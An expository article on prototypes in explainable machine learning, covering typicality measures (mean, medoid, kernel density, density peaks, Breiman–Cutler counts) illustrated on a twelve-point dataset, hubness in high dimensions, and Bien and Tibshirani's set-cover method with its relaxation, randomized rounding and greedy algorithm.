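# Prototypes: explaining a classifier by typical training examples of each class

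## What is a prototype, and what is it meant to explain?

In machine learning, a prototype is a real training example that represents its class because many other members of the class resemble it. A few prototypes from each class give people an overview of a dataset too large to look through. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable, also offer prototypes as an overview of a classifier trained on the data.

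A classifier is a program that takes a description of an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write it as a function h(x) = y, where x is a list of numbers called features and y is a class label. Developers collect a training set, which is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of examples and their labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. A widely used training set from the US Postal Service holds 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 16 × 16 grey pixels, so x consists of 256 numbers, and y is one of the ten digits.

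Once examples are lists of numbers, one can measure the distance between them. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. Two images with nearly the same pixels are close together by this measure, but an upright 7 and a slanted 7 can be far apart because they can differ in many pixels. For postal digits, *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) therefore also used a distance designed to discount slant and line thickness. Which examples count as close or typical depends on the distance chosen.

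An explanation of a classifier can be local or global. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why a bank's model rejected a customer's loan application. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it. Prototypes are normally a global explanation because the list of prototypes is the same for every input.

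### Prototypes among other explanations by example

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys explanations that consist of training examples. It describes prototypes as "representative of each class in a dense zone of the dataset". A dense zone is a part of the data space where many training examples lie close together, so an unusual example with no near neighbours is not a prototype, even if its label is certain. A class may have more than one dense zone, in which case different prototypes can represent different clusters within the class.

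Bien and Tibshirani add that a prototype should be far from examples of other classes, as well as close to many training examples of its own. Among the postal digits, their method picked enough 7s to show that some people write the digit with a serif and others without, and it skipped the 7s that look too much like a 1. They wanted a person who had seen only the prototypes to have a good sense of the whole training set.

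Several other kinds of explanation also present training examples and are easy to confuse with prototypes. Suppose a classifier has labelled a new handwritten digit as a 7.

- The nearest similar example is the training image closest to the new one, perhaps a 7 in much the same hand. It can support this prediction, or show where a mistake came from, but it carries no information about inputs far away.
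- A counterfactual is the closest example that the classifier puts in a different class, say a 1 with a small hook at the top. It shows how near the new image lies to the decision boundary, the border at which the classifier's output changes.
- An influential example is one whose removal from the training set would noticeably change the trained classifier. Outliers can have a great deal of influence, and an outlier is a poor candidate for a prototype.
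- A criticism, a term from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, is an example that the prototypes represent badly and that a person therefore sees alongside them.

Prototypes don't require a new digit, unlike the similar example and the counterfactual, which would be different images if the digit were different.

### Why a real example and not an average

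Summarizing a class of handwritten digits by its average image gives a blur, because each writer puts the strokes in slightly different places. Using the postal digits, Bien and Tibshirani divided the images of each digit into ten clusters with k-means, which represents each cluster by its average. They compared these hundred averages with roughly a hundred prototypes from their own method, and the prototypes were sharper and more varied. For other kinds of data, an average can be impossible to interpret. If each example is an English word, for instance, a weighted sum of several hundred words has no readable meaning.

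A second model could instead generate an ideal member of each class. Poché and colleagues restrict their survey to real examples, partly because generative methods often fail to produce plausible examples when the data have many features. A training example is plausible because it actually occurred. Their other reason is that people more readily accept an explanation that does not use one model to explain another.

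Prototypes that need not be training examples can be placed wherever they best separate the classes. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that this freedom can reduce classification error, especially when there are many features. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, observe that such invented points may be physically impossible, which does not matter if the only goal is to tell the classes apart. Whether a prototype is physically possible does matter a good deal when a person has to look at it.

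### Where the idea came from

The word "prototype" came into this field from the psychology of categories. An older view held that a category has a definition, a set of features that all its members share. Wittgenstein's counterexample was games. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in various ways but have no single feature in common. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began to study this idea experimentally. Her *Principles of Categorization* defines prototypes as the clearest cases of category membership, as judged by people. People agree closely on these judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute, and they are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs than an atypical one. They will say that a penguin is "technically" a bird, but would not use that word for a robin.

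Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also found that typical members of a category share more attributes with its other members, and fewer with members of neighbouring categories, than less typical members do. Bien and Tibshirani later placed nearly the same two conditions on training examples. But Rosch warned against taking the prototype of a natural category to be one particular member. Speaking of "a prototype", she wrote, was "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of how typical members are. Machine learning methods do select particular members as prototypes, and a different method or distance measure may well select others.

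Psychologists later built two families of mathematical models. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes a prototype model as one in which the mind represents a category by the average of its members and compares each new item with that average. An exemplar model keeps all the remembered members and adds up the new item's similarity to each of them. The average leaves out how much the members vary. Watermelons vary in size far more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon, but the two averages don't show this. The exemplar model keeps that information, but it is hard to believe that people store and consult every example they have met.

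Laboratory results mostly favoured exemplar models, but largely with simple artificial stimuli. When Battleday and colleagues collected more than 500,000 judgments of 10,000 photographs, simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. People may use both. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned participants who were learning to tell apart two invented species of cartoon animal, and found signs of both kinds of representation in different brain regions. In explainable AI, a prototype is a single stored member of a class, like an exemplar, but a method selects it for being central, like a psychologist's prototype.

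The idea that an example can justify an answer comes from case-based reasoning. A case-based system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case, reusing its solution, revising that solution where it does not fit, and retaining whatever may help next time. According to Poché and colleagues, the approach became popular in fields such as medicine, where a system has to justify its results, because it resembles how people draw on past experience in new situations. They add that the retrieved cases are natural explanations of the system's output.

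### Data reduction and the nearest-prototype rule

Many of the algorithms have a more practical origin. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which dates from the 1950s, gives a new input the class of the closest training example. It has to store the whole training set and, in its basic form, search all of it for every prediction, so researchers looked for small subsets that would work nearly as well.

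Replacing the full training set by such a subset gives the nearest-prototype classifier. Let 𝒫ₗ be the set of prototypes for class l, and d(x, z) the distance between a new input x and a prototype z. Bien and Tibshirani write the rule as

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\min_{l}\ \min_{z \in \mathcal{P}_l} d(x, z).$$

The inner minimum finds, for each class, the distance from x to that class's closest prototype. The outer step returns the class with the smallest distance. If every training example is a prototype, the rule is the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. If each class has only one prototype, the class average, the rule is what Zubek and Kuncheva call the nearest mean classifier. They match the first extreme to pure exemplar theory in psychology and the second to pure prototype theory. The rule is also useful for explanation because it makes a list of prototypes testable. Anyone who has the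 list and the distance can classify new inputs and count the errors.

Two early algorithms gave nearly opposite answers to the question of which examples the subset should contain. Peter Hart's condensing method of 1968 starts with a store of one randomly chosen training example. It goes through the other examples in random order and adds each one whose nearest example in the store belongs to a different class. It repeats this until a complete pass adds nothing. The final store classifies the entire training set correctly, though its contents depend on the order in which the method visits the examples. The store ends up with mostly examples near the boundaries between classes, because it usually classifies examples deep inside a class correctly without adding them.

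Wilson's editing method of 1972 starts from the complete set and removes noise. It finds the k nearest neighbours of each example and marks the example for deletion if those neighbours would give it the wrong class. The remaining examples tend to lie in the interior of their classes, where neighbours share a class.

If the aim is a smaller classifier, there is a good argument for keeping the examples near the class boundary. Deleting an example surrounded by its own class usually changes no predictions, because another member of the class takes its place as nearest neighbour. Near a boundary, a single deletion can move the boundary. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2025) calls this the boundary-proximity principle and presents it as common to all prototype methods. That seems too strong, since Wilson's method tends to remove examples near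 the boundary, but the principle does describe much of the work on data reduction.

An explanation needs typical examples. A 7 that could pass for a 1 may help fix the border between the two digits, but a person who took it for a typical 7 would get a false idea of the class. Bien and Tibshirani contrast their method, which keeps examples from the most homogeneous regions, with condensing methods, which keep the border cases. Researchers in both areas call their results prototypes, so a paper on "prototype selection" may be about choosing typical examples or about discarding them. Some authors, including Eckert and colleagues, also use "prototype" for invented points such as cluster averages.

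### What people use prototypes for

Poché and colleagues distinguish three uses of prototypes. The first is to describe data. Methods for this use select prototypes based on the training examples, usually with their labels, and don't use the classifier. According to the survey, most methods select prototypes this way.

The second use is to explain a classifier after it has been trained. An analyst can run the prototypes through the classifier and see which ones it gets wrong, since an error on a typical example points to a weakness. The analyst can also use the classifier to help choose the prototypes, either by considering its outputs or by measuring distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent inputs internally.

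In the third use, the prototypes are part of the classifier, which classifies an input by comparing it with them. The nearest-prototype rule is the simplest case, and some neural networks similarly compare the input with patches of training images.

A list of the first kind says something about a classifier only in so far as the classifier has followed the data.

### A twelve-point dataset

Several of the difficulties with prototypes appear in a dataset small enough to check by hand. It has twelve training examples, one feature and two classes. Class A has seven examples, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 14 and 15. Class B has five, at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The distance between two examples is the absolute difference between their values.

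```
0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10  11  12  13  14  15
A  A  A  A  A  .  B  B  B  B  B   .   .   .   A   A
```

Class B forms one dense region. Class A is multimodal, meaning its members form two or more separate clusters. Five of its examples are at the low end and two are at the high end, with all of class B in between. A classifier that labels all twelve examples correctly must change from A to B somewhere between 4 and 6, and back to A somewhere between 10 and 14. The second gap is twice as wide as the first and contains no training examples, so two classifiers can label all twelve examples correctly and still give different labels to an input at 12.

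## What makes one training example typical of its class?

A computer needs a formula for typicality to pick the most typical member of a class. Four common formulas score an example by its distance to the class average, its total distance to the other members, how densely the class fills the space around it, or how many of its nearest neighbours belong to the class. In the twelve-point dataset, class B is a single symmetrical cluster, and the example at 8 ranks as most typical by the first three formulas, whereas in class A a different example ranks first under each of the three.

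### The mean and the medoid

The simplest approach averages the features of the n members of a class, x₁, …, xₙ, and takes the member closest to that average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad p = \arg\min_{i}\ d(x_i, \bar{x}).$$

The mean of the seven values in class A is 39/7, or about 5.57. The example closest to this mean in the whole dataset is at 6, but it belongs to class B. The closest member of class A is at 4, which is at the edge of the larger cluster and closer to class B than any other member of class A.

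The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members:

$$p = \arg\min_{i}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The medoid requires only distances, so it also works for data that cannot be averaged, such as words. In class A the medoid is 3, with a total distance of 30, against 31 for both 2 and 4. The larger cluster alone would have its medoid at 2. Moving from 2 to 3 adds 1 to the total distance within that cluster but subtracts 2 from the total distance to the far pair at 14 and 15, so the pair shifts the medoid away from the cluster's centre.

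The far pair pulls the mean harder. With Euclidean distance, the member closest to the mean is also the one with the smallest total *squared* distance to the others, because

$$\sum_{j} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = n\,\lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j} \lVert x_j - \bar{x}\rVert^2$$

and the last term is the same for every i. Squaring gives remote members extra weight. If the far pair moved out to 140 and 150, the mean would go to about 43, while the medoid would stay at 3.

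### Kernel density estimation

The mean and the medoid depend on every member of the class, however distant, while a density score counts only nearby members. A crude density score is the number of members within a fixed distance of a point, but then a member just inside the limit counts fully and one just outside isn't counted. A kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples, makes this cutoff gradual. For example, the kernel max(0, 1 − distance/3) is 1 for identical examples, 2/3 at distance 1, 1/3 at distance 2, and 0 at distance 3 or more.

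Kernel density estimation averages these scores over the class:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_h(x, x_j).$$

The subscript h is the width of the kernel, here 3. With one feature there is an easy way to picture the formula, which *DEANN* (2021), a paper on computing such sums quickly, describes for the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel. Draw a bump centred on each training example, and the estimate at any point is the average height of the bumps there. (A true probability density must also have a total area of 1. That takes one more constant, which doesn't affect which point scores highest.)

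At example 2, the scores from its cluster are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 3. The sums are 2.67 at 1 and 3, and 1.67 at 14 and 15. The densest example is therefore 2, the middle of the larger cluster. The far pair, 14 and 15, adds nothing to the sum at 2 and cannot shift the densest example away from it.

### Local density peaks

A density estimate can have several peaks. In class A, the estimate drops to zero between 7 and 11 and rises again around 14 and 15. A method that takes every local peak as a prototype will therefore represent both clusters, but it needs a way to tell a separate peak from an ordinary member in a dense area.

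Alex Rodriguez and Alessandro Laio proposed a popular solution in 2014. As *Evidential community detection based on density peaks* (2018) sets it out, the method calculates two numbers for each example i. One is the local density ρᵢ, a count of the examples within a cut-off distance. The other is the distance to the nearest example of higher density:

$$\delta_i = \min_{j:\ \rho_j > \rho_i} d(x_i, x_j).$$

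The densest example has no denser neighbour, so its δ is by convention its distance to the farthest example. An ordinary member of a cluster has a small δ because a denser example is close by, while a peak has a large ρ and a large δ. With the kernel sums of class A as densities, δ is 1 for the examples at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and 13 for the example at 2. The examples at 14 and 15 are equally dense, so the nearest denser example for both is the one at 4, which gives them δ values of 10 and 11. A person would choose the example at 2 and either the one at 14 or the one at 15 as prototypes from these values.

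Someone still has to decide how large is large enough. *DADApy* (2022), which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, calls this arbitrary choice an obvious source of errors. The package includes a later variant of the method that starts with all local peaks and tests whether each is statistically significant.

Some authors use the phrase "local peaks" for something else. Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning*, describe their prototypes as local peaks of the data density, but their density is

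$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - \mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2},$$

where μ is the mean and σ² measures the spread. This quantity depends only on the distance to the mean, so it has a single peak. For class A it comes to 0.72 at the example 2 and 0.74 at 9, a class B example that is 5 away from the nearest members of class A.

### Breiman and Cutler's neighbour count

Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler devised a different rule for the random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote. Each tree sorts an example through a series of questions about its features until it arrives at an end point, or terminal node. The proximity of two examples, as Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) define it in *Tree Space Prototypes*, is the fraction of trees in which they arrive at the same terminal node. This gives each example a list of its k nearest neighbours, Nₖ(i). For class c the rule finds the example whose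 list holds the most members of that class:

$$i_c = \arg\max_{i}\ \bigl|\{\, j \in N_k(i) : y_j = c \,\}\bigr|.$$

Breiman and Cutler, quoted by Kuchar (2026) in *RFX-Fuse*, define the prototype as the median of each feature among the neighbours, so it is not this example itself. The prototype comes with the 25th and 75th percentiles as an estimate of its stability. If they are far apart, the neighbours differ a lot in that feature. For a categorical feature, software uses the most frequent category.

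Taking each feature separately can produce a case that never occurred. Suppose three neighbouring patients each have one symptom, and no two have the same one. Each symptom is absent in two of the three patients, so the prototype is a patient with no symptoms. To get a real example, one can stop at the first step and use i_c, as Tan and colleagues did when they compared this rule with others.

The twelve-point dataset shows another weakness of the rule, if we use ordinary distance in place of forest proximity. Liaw's *Prototypes of groups* describes a version for the statistics language R whose default k is one less than the size of the smallest class, so k is 4 here. The examples at 0, 1 and 2 then all have four neighbours from class A. The rule can't choose between them because it counts neighbours but ignores how close they are. An example at the outer edge of a cluster therefore does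 as well as one in the middle, if that edge faces away from the other class.

Breiman and Cutler find a second prototype by repeating the procedure without the k neighbours already used. In class A, removing the cluster from 0 to 4 leaves 14 and 15. The four nearest neighbours of 14 are 15, 10, 9 and 8, and the last three belong to class B. The median of the four is 9.5, which is well within class B's range, so the medians are sensible only if they leave out members of other classes. Liaw's function avoids this problem by computing only one prototype per class.

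Tan and colleagues tried to improve on the rule. For a class with m members in a sample of n, they look for an example whose m closest neighbours mostly share its class and whose n − m furthest ones mostly don't. The second condition makes almost no difference, because every class member missing from the close group must be in the far group.

### Why the definitions disagree

| Class A example | Distance to mean | Total distance | Kernel sum (width 3) | Class A among 4 nearest |
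|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.57 | 39 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 34 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.57 | 31 | **3.00** | 4 |
| 3 | 2.57 | **30** | 2.67 | 3 or 4 (tie) |
| 4 | **1.57** | 31 | 2.00 | 2 or 3 (tie) |
| 14 | 8.43 | 61 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 15 | 9.43 | 66 | 1.67 | 1 |

With a wide enough kernel, the density peak is either the medoid or the example closest to the mean, depending on the kernel's shape. If h is at least 15, the kernel max(0, 1 − distance/h) reaches every pair in class A, and an example's kernel sum is exactly 7 − (total distance)/h, so the densest example is the medoid. A very wide Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2h²), is nearly equal to 1 − distance²/2h², so the densest example is the one closest to the mean. The three definitions differ in how much weight they give to distant members. This weighting makes no difference in a single symmetrical cluster such as class B, so a large gap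 between the three answers is an easily computed sign that a class may be lopsided or have more than one cluster.

Of these scores, only Breiman and Cutler's count uses the other classes, which is why the example at 4 scores badly on it despite being closest to the mean. Bien and Tibshirani require a prototype to be far from other classes, but scores based on the mean, the medoid or the density of a single class don't measure this distance.

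When a class may be multimodal, the density peak seems the best of the four for an overview made of real examples. It is the only one that reliably lies in a cluster, at least when there are few features and the kernel width is reasonable.

### What the density depends on

Kernel width is the analyst's most obvious choice. With a width of 1, no two members of class A are close enough to add to each other's score, so all seven tie. For any width between 2 and 12, the densest example is 2. Above 12, the kernel reaches the far pair, and the densest example becomes 3. *Clustering* (2022) reports that the inventors of density peaks claim their method is robust to this kind of choice, because only relative densities matter. Class A fits that claim over a wide range of widths, but not at either extreme.

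The units of the features also affect which examples are close to each other. For a person aged 30 who is 1.60 metres tall, the distance to someone aged 31 who is 1.95 metres tall is about 1.06 with height in metres and about 35 with height in centimetres. The distance to someone aged 33 who is 1.60 metres tall is 3 in both cases. The 31-year-old is therefore closer when height is in metres, but the 33-year-old is closer when it is in centimetres. The usual remedy is to rescale each feature to the same spread, but this is also a choice, because it treats all features as equally important.

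The third choice is how to measure distance. Forest proximity doesn't depend on the units of the features, because trees only compare features with thresholds, and a change of units rescales the thresholds too. It also counts two examples as close when they differ only in features that matter little for the label. When the distance comes from a trained model like this, the definition of "typical" depends on the classifier.

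### Distances in high dimensions

Each feature adds a dimension to the space of examples, and a density estimate needs many more examples as the dimensions increase. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, calculates that matching the accuracy reached with 100 examples and one feature takes roughly six times as many examples with three features. The standard formula behind this figure, for a smooth density, is 100^((4+d)/5) examples for d features, which gives about 63,000 for eight features and 10¹⁰⁴ for the 256 pixels of a postal digit.

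The distances also become nearly equal. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the m terms are independent with mean μ and variance σ², the typical distance grows like √(mμ), but its standard deviation settles at about σ/(2√μ). The relative spread is therefore

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{m}},$$

as Lopez Fune (2026) derives in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, and it shrinks towards zero as features accumulate. For points drawn from a standard bell curve in each of three dimensions, a typical distance is about 2.3, give or take 1. In 300 dimensions it is about 24.5, still give or take 1. In a sample of 10,000 such distances, *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found none below 20.

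Adding a little noise to the data can change an example's nearest neighbour. In Lopez Fune's experiments with artificial data, this happened more often as the number of dimensions increased.

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues found that the contrast between the distances to the nearest and farthest points fades with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They described an important exception, in which the data form separate tight clusters and a new point falls inside one of them. That cluster remains clearly closer than the others, but which point within it is nearest soon means very little as dimensions are added. For prototypes, this suggests that an algorithm may place an example in the right cluster with some confidence yet have little basis for calling one member of the cluster the most typical.

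### Hubs

High dimensions also produce hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared in the other points' lists of five nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, the counts were almost symmetric around their average of five, with a skewness of 0.12 (zero means perfect symmetry). In 100 dimensions, the skewness was 19.2 for bell-curve data, and a few points appeared in hundreds of lists.

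The cause is a small difference in how central the points are. Measure positions x and y from the centre of the data. In high dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2.$$

The x nearest to a given y is then usually the one with the smallest ‖x‖, so many different y have the same nearest x. Radovanović and colleagues found that in clustered data such points, called hubs, tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster.

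The most central example of a class may not closely resemble any other example. The medoid of a high-dimensional class is likely to be a hub because it has the smallest total distance to the rest. Radovanović and colleagues observe that hubs lie where there are few other points, yet are closer to most points than those points are to one another. In the 300-dimensional example, even the exact centre is about 17 away from a typical point, and the region around it is almost empty, unlike the crowded middle of a one-dimensional bell curve.

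Hubs can also distort Breiman and Cutler's count, because the same few examples fill many neighbour lists and their class labels determine many of the scores.

Real data give less extreme measurements than random points because real features depend on one another. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 datasets, including one of 5,620 handwritten digits with 64 features. They estimated that the digits varied in only about ten independent ways. When they shuffled the values within each feature to destroy the dependence, the skewness rose from 1.1 to 3.8. Ten dimensions are still a lot for density estimation, which would require about 400,000 examples by the formula above.

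Embeddings from recent neural networks also have hubs. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, measured them in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using two image networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3. With DINOv2's 1,024-number embeddings, 10% of the images were never among the five nearest neighbours of any other image. The figure was 20% with DINOv3's 4,096-number embeddings, and would be under 1% without hubs.

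Salvy and colleagues can almost eliminate the effect by repeatedly rescaling distances until the average distance to the nearest neighbours is the same for every example. That makes neighbour lists more trustworthy, but it also evens out the density, so a method that looks for density peaks would find none.

### Is the most typical example the least informative?

One objection to prototypes is that typical examples convey little information. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log p units of information, so the most probable outcome carries the least. Similarly, an engineer who already knows what a 7 looks like learns little from an ordinary 7, and would learn more from a 7 that could be mistaken for a 1.

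−log p measures how surprising an example is to someone who already knows the probabilities, and a person who needs an overview does not know them yet. Ordinary examples can surprise even an expert. If the "pneumonia" example in the densest region of a set of X-rays shows a portable scanner's marker in the corner, that is worth knowing because many other images are like it.

Typical examples can also help locate the boundary between classes. In the twelve-point dataset, a nearest-prototype classifier puts the boundary at 5 whether its prototypes are the central examples 2 and 8 or the border examples 4 and 6, and it labels ten of the twelve examples correctly. The central examples work as well as the border ones here because the two facing clusters are equally wide. If one were much wider, the midpoint between their centres would be the wrong place for the boundary.

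Tan and colleagues tested nearest-prototype classifiers with as few as one typical example per class. On Fisher's iris data, a classifier using three flowers chosen by Breiman and Cutler's count labeled 87% of the test flowers correctly. Using nine medoids, three for each species, raised this to 90%, a difference of one flower in a test set of 30. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy was 71% with two patients as prototypes and 76% with the complete training set of 461. About 65% of the patients in this dataset do not have diabetes, so always answering "no" would do nearly as well as the two prototypes.

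The objection is stronger for the third dataset, which contains six types of glass. One example per type classified 40% of the test samples correctly, compared with 56% for three medoids per type and 67% for 27 prototypes from Bien and Tibshirani's method. The methods used different distance measures, so the number of prototypes may not explain the whole gap, but one typical piece of each type left out much of what distinguishes the types.

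## How are prototypes chosen by covering each class?

Scoring examples one at a time works badly when a class needs several prototypes. The three members of class A with the highest kernel sums are 1, 2 and 3, so choosing the top three would show one cluster three times and leave out 14 and 15. Bien and Tibshirani avoid this by choosing the prototypes of a class as a set, in which each new member must represent examples the others miss.

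### Three aims

The method starts with a radius, ε. The ball around each training example contains all points closer to it than ε, and a prototype covers the examples inside its ball. With one feature, a ball is an interval, so at a radius of 2.5 the ball around 2 runs from −0.5 to 4.5 and covers all five examples in the larger cluster of class A.

Bien and Tibshirani want the prototypes of a class to

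- cover as many training examples of that class as possible,
- cover as few examples of other classes as possible, and
- be as few as possible.

These aims conflict. Adding prototypes covers more of the class but makes the list longer. Near a border between classes, every ball that covers a certain example may also cover several examples of another class, so leaving that example uncovered can be better.

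The method starts from set cover, a classic computer science problem of finding the smallest number of sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element. Here the sets are the balls and the elements are the training examples. Ordinary set cover ignores class labels and requires every example to be covered. Bien and Tibshirani use a "prize-collecting" version, which allows examples to be left uncovered but adds a penalty for each one.

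### The integer program

An integer program minimizes a sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In this one, the variable αⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is 1 if example xⱼ is a prototype for class l, and 0 if not. The sum to minimize is

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(l)} + \sum_{i} (\xi_i + \eta_i).$$

The ξᵢ and ηᵢ are slack variables, which allow a solution to break a constraint at a price. Each training example xᵢ, with label yᵢ, has one of each. The variable ξᵢ belongs to the constraint

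$$\sum_{j:\ x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(y_i)} \ \ge\ 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where B(xⱼ) is the ball around xⱼ. The left side counts the prototypes of its own class that cover xᵢ. If there are none, ξᵢ has to be 1. The variable ηᵢ belongs to the constraint

$$\sum_{\substack{j:\ x_i \in B(x_j) \\ l \neq y_i}} \alpha_j^{(l)} \ \le\ \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \ge 0,$$

whose left side counts the prototypes of other classes that cover xᵢ. An example inside the balls of three such prototypes therefore adds 3 to the total, while an uncovered example adds 1.

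Each prototype adds a penalty of λ, which Bien and Tibshirani usually set to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Keeping all n examples as prototypes would then add a total penalty of 1, the same as leaving a single example uncovered. With λ this small, it does little more than break ties between solutions that cover the data equally well, so the radius is the only setting left to tune.

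The program allows an example to be a prototype for a class other than its own. A badly written 7 surrounded by 1s could represent the 1s. The documentation for Seldon's *ProtoSelect*, a current software version, includes a warning about this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, restates the program so that each example has a single variable and can represent only its own class. That version seems better for an explanation, since a person looking at the prototypes of "1" will assume they are 1s.

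### Why each class can be solved separately

Because the program minimizes the sum, it never sets ηᵢ higher than the constraint requires. The sum of all the ηᵢ is therefore the total number of wrong coverings, and one can count these by prototype instead of by example. If xⱼ is a prototype for class l, it adds one for every example of another class inside its ball. That number is the same whatever other prototypes there are, so it can be part of a fixed price:

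$$C_l(j) = \lambda + \bigl|B(x_j) \cap (\mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}_l)\bigr|.$$

Here 𝒳 is the whole training set and 𝒳ₗ is the part with label l. For each class, the problem is now to minimize

$$\sum_j C_l(j)\,\alpha_j^{(l)} + \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{X}_l} \xi_i$$

under the ξ constraint for members of that class. No term involves the prototypes of two classes, so a computer can solve ten small problems for the ten digits instead of one large one. The other classes still matter, through the prices. At a radius of 2.5, the example at 2 costs 1/12 as a prototype for class A, and the example at 4 costs 1 + 1/12 because its ball contains the class B example at 6.

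Splitting the problem by class depends on penalizing every wrong covering. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor's set covering machine, a two-class classifier from 2002 with a very similar optimization program, uses a greedy algorithm that penalizes each wrongly covered example only once. With three or more classes, such a rule would link the classes' problems, because the penalty for a "1" prototype that covers a 7 would depend on whether a "9" prototype already covered the same 7.

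### Why an exact solution is out of reach

With 7,291 candidates, there are 2⁷²⁹¹ possible lists for one class, a number with 2,195 digits. An algorithm doesn't have to try them all, but set cover is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. No one has found such an algorithm. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, under a standard assumption, no fast approximation algorithm can guarantee a cover much smaller than ln n times the size of the smallest.

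These results are about the worst case. With a single feature, the balls are intervals, and a simple algorithm finds the smallest cover. With two features, the problem is already NP-hard for discs of equal size.

### Linear relaxation and random rounding

One way around the difficulty is to let each αⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that standard software can solve. Its minimum is never higher than the objective value of the best set of whole prototypes, because every such set is still an allowed solution. But the solution may set some αⱼ to a fraction such as 1/3, and a prototype can't be partly selected.

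Suppose a class has four examples at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the radius is 1.2. A ball centered on one corner covers that corner and the two next to it, but not the opposite one. Covering all four corners therefore takes two prototypes, whereas the linear program gives each corner a value of 1/3, for a total of 4/3.

To get back to whole prototypes, Bien and Tibshirani treat the values as probabilities. For a class with m examples, the procedure is:

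1. Start with no prototypes, and with no examples excused from being covered.
2. Add each candidate to the list with probability αⱼ, and excuse each example with probability ξᵢ, using the values from the linear program.
3. Repeat step 2 about 2 ln m times, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
4. Accept the result if each example is either covered or excused, and if the total cost is at most 2 ln m times the linear optimum. Otherwise start again.

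The logarithm comes from the chance of missing an example. In one round, the probability that xᵢ is neither covered nor excused is

$$(1-\xi_i)\prod_{j:\ x_i \in B(x_j)} (1-\alpha_j) \ \le\ e^{-\left(\xi_i + \sum_j \alpha_j\right)} \ \le\ \frac{1}{e},$$

since the linear program makes the sum in the exponent at least 1. After 2 ln m rounds the probability is at most 1/m², so the expected number of missed examples in the whole class is at most 1/m. For the square, one round misses a given corner 30% of the time, and three rounds miss it less than 3% of the time.

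For the 1,194 training images of "0", the objective value is guaranteed to be at most about 14 times the optimum, which is a loose bound. An earlier version, in Bien and Tibshirani's *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), had a weaker guarantee. It repeated a single rounding a few hundred times and kept the result with the lowest objective value, but the paper proved only that the expected value for one rounding exceeds the optimum by at most n/e, or about 2,700 errors for the postal digits.

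### The greedy algorithm

The method that Bien and Tibshirani prefer is greedy selection, which chooses prototypes one at a time and always takes the one that improves the objective most. Adding xⱼ to the list for class l improves it by

$$\Delta\mathrm{Obj}(x_j, l) = \Delta\xi - \Delta\eta - \lambda.$$

Δξ is the number of class l examples in the ball that no prototype of class l covers yet. Δη is the number of examples of other classes in the ball. The algorithm is short:

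1. Start with an empty list for every class.
2. Calculate the improvement for every candidate and every class.
3. If the largest improvement is positive, add that candidate to that list and return to step 2. If not, stop.

This method needs no linear program, which proved slow and memory-intensive on large datasets. It chooses the same prototypes every time, apart from ties, and puts them in a useful order, because the early ones cover the most examples.

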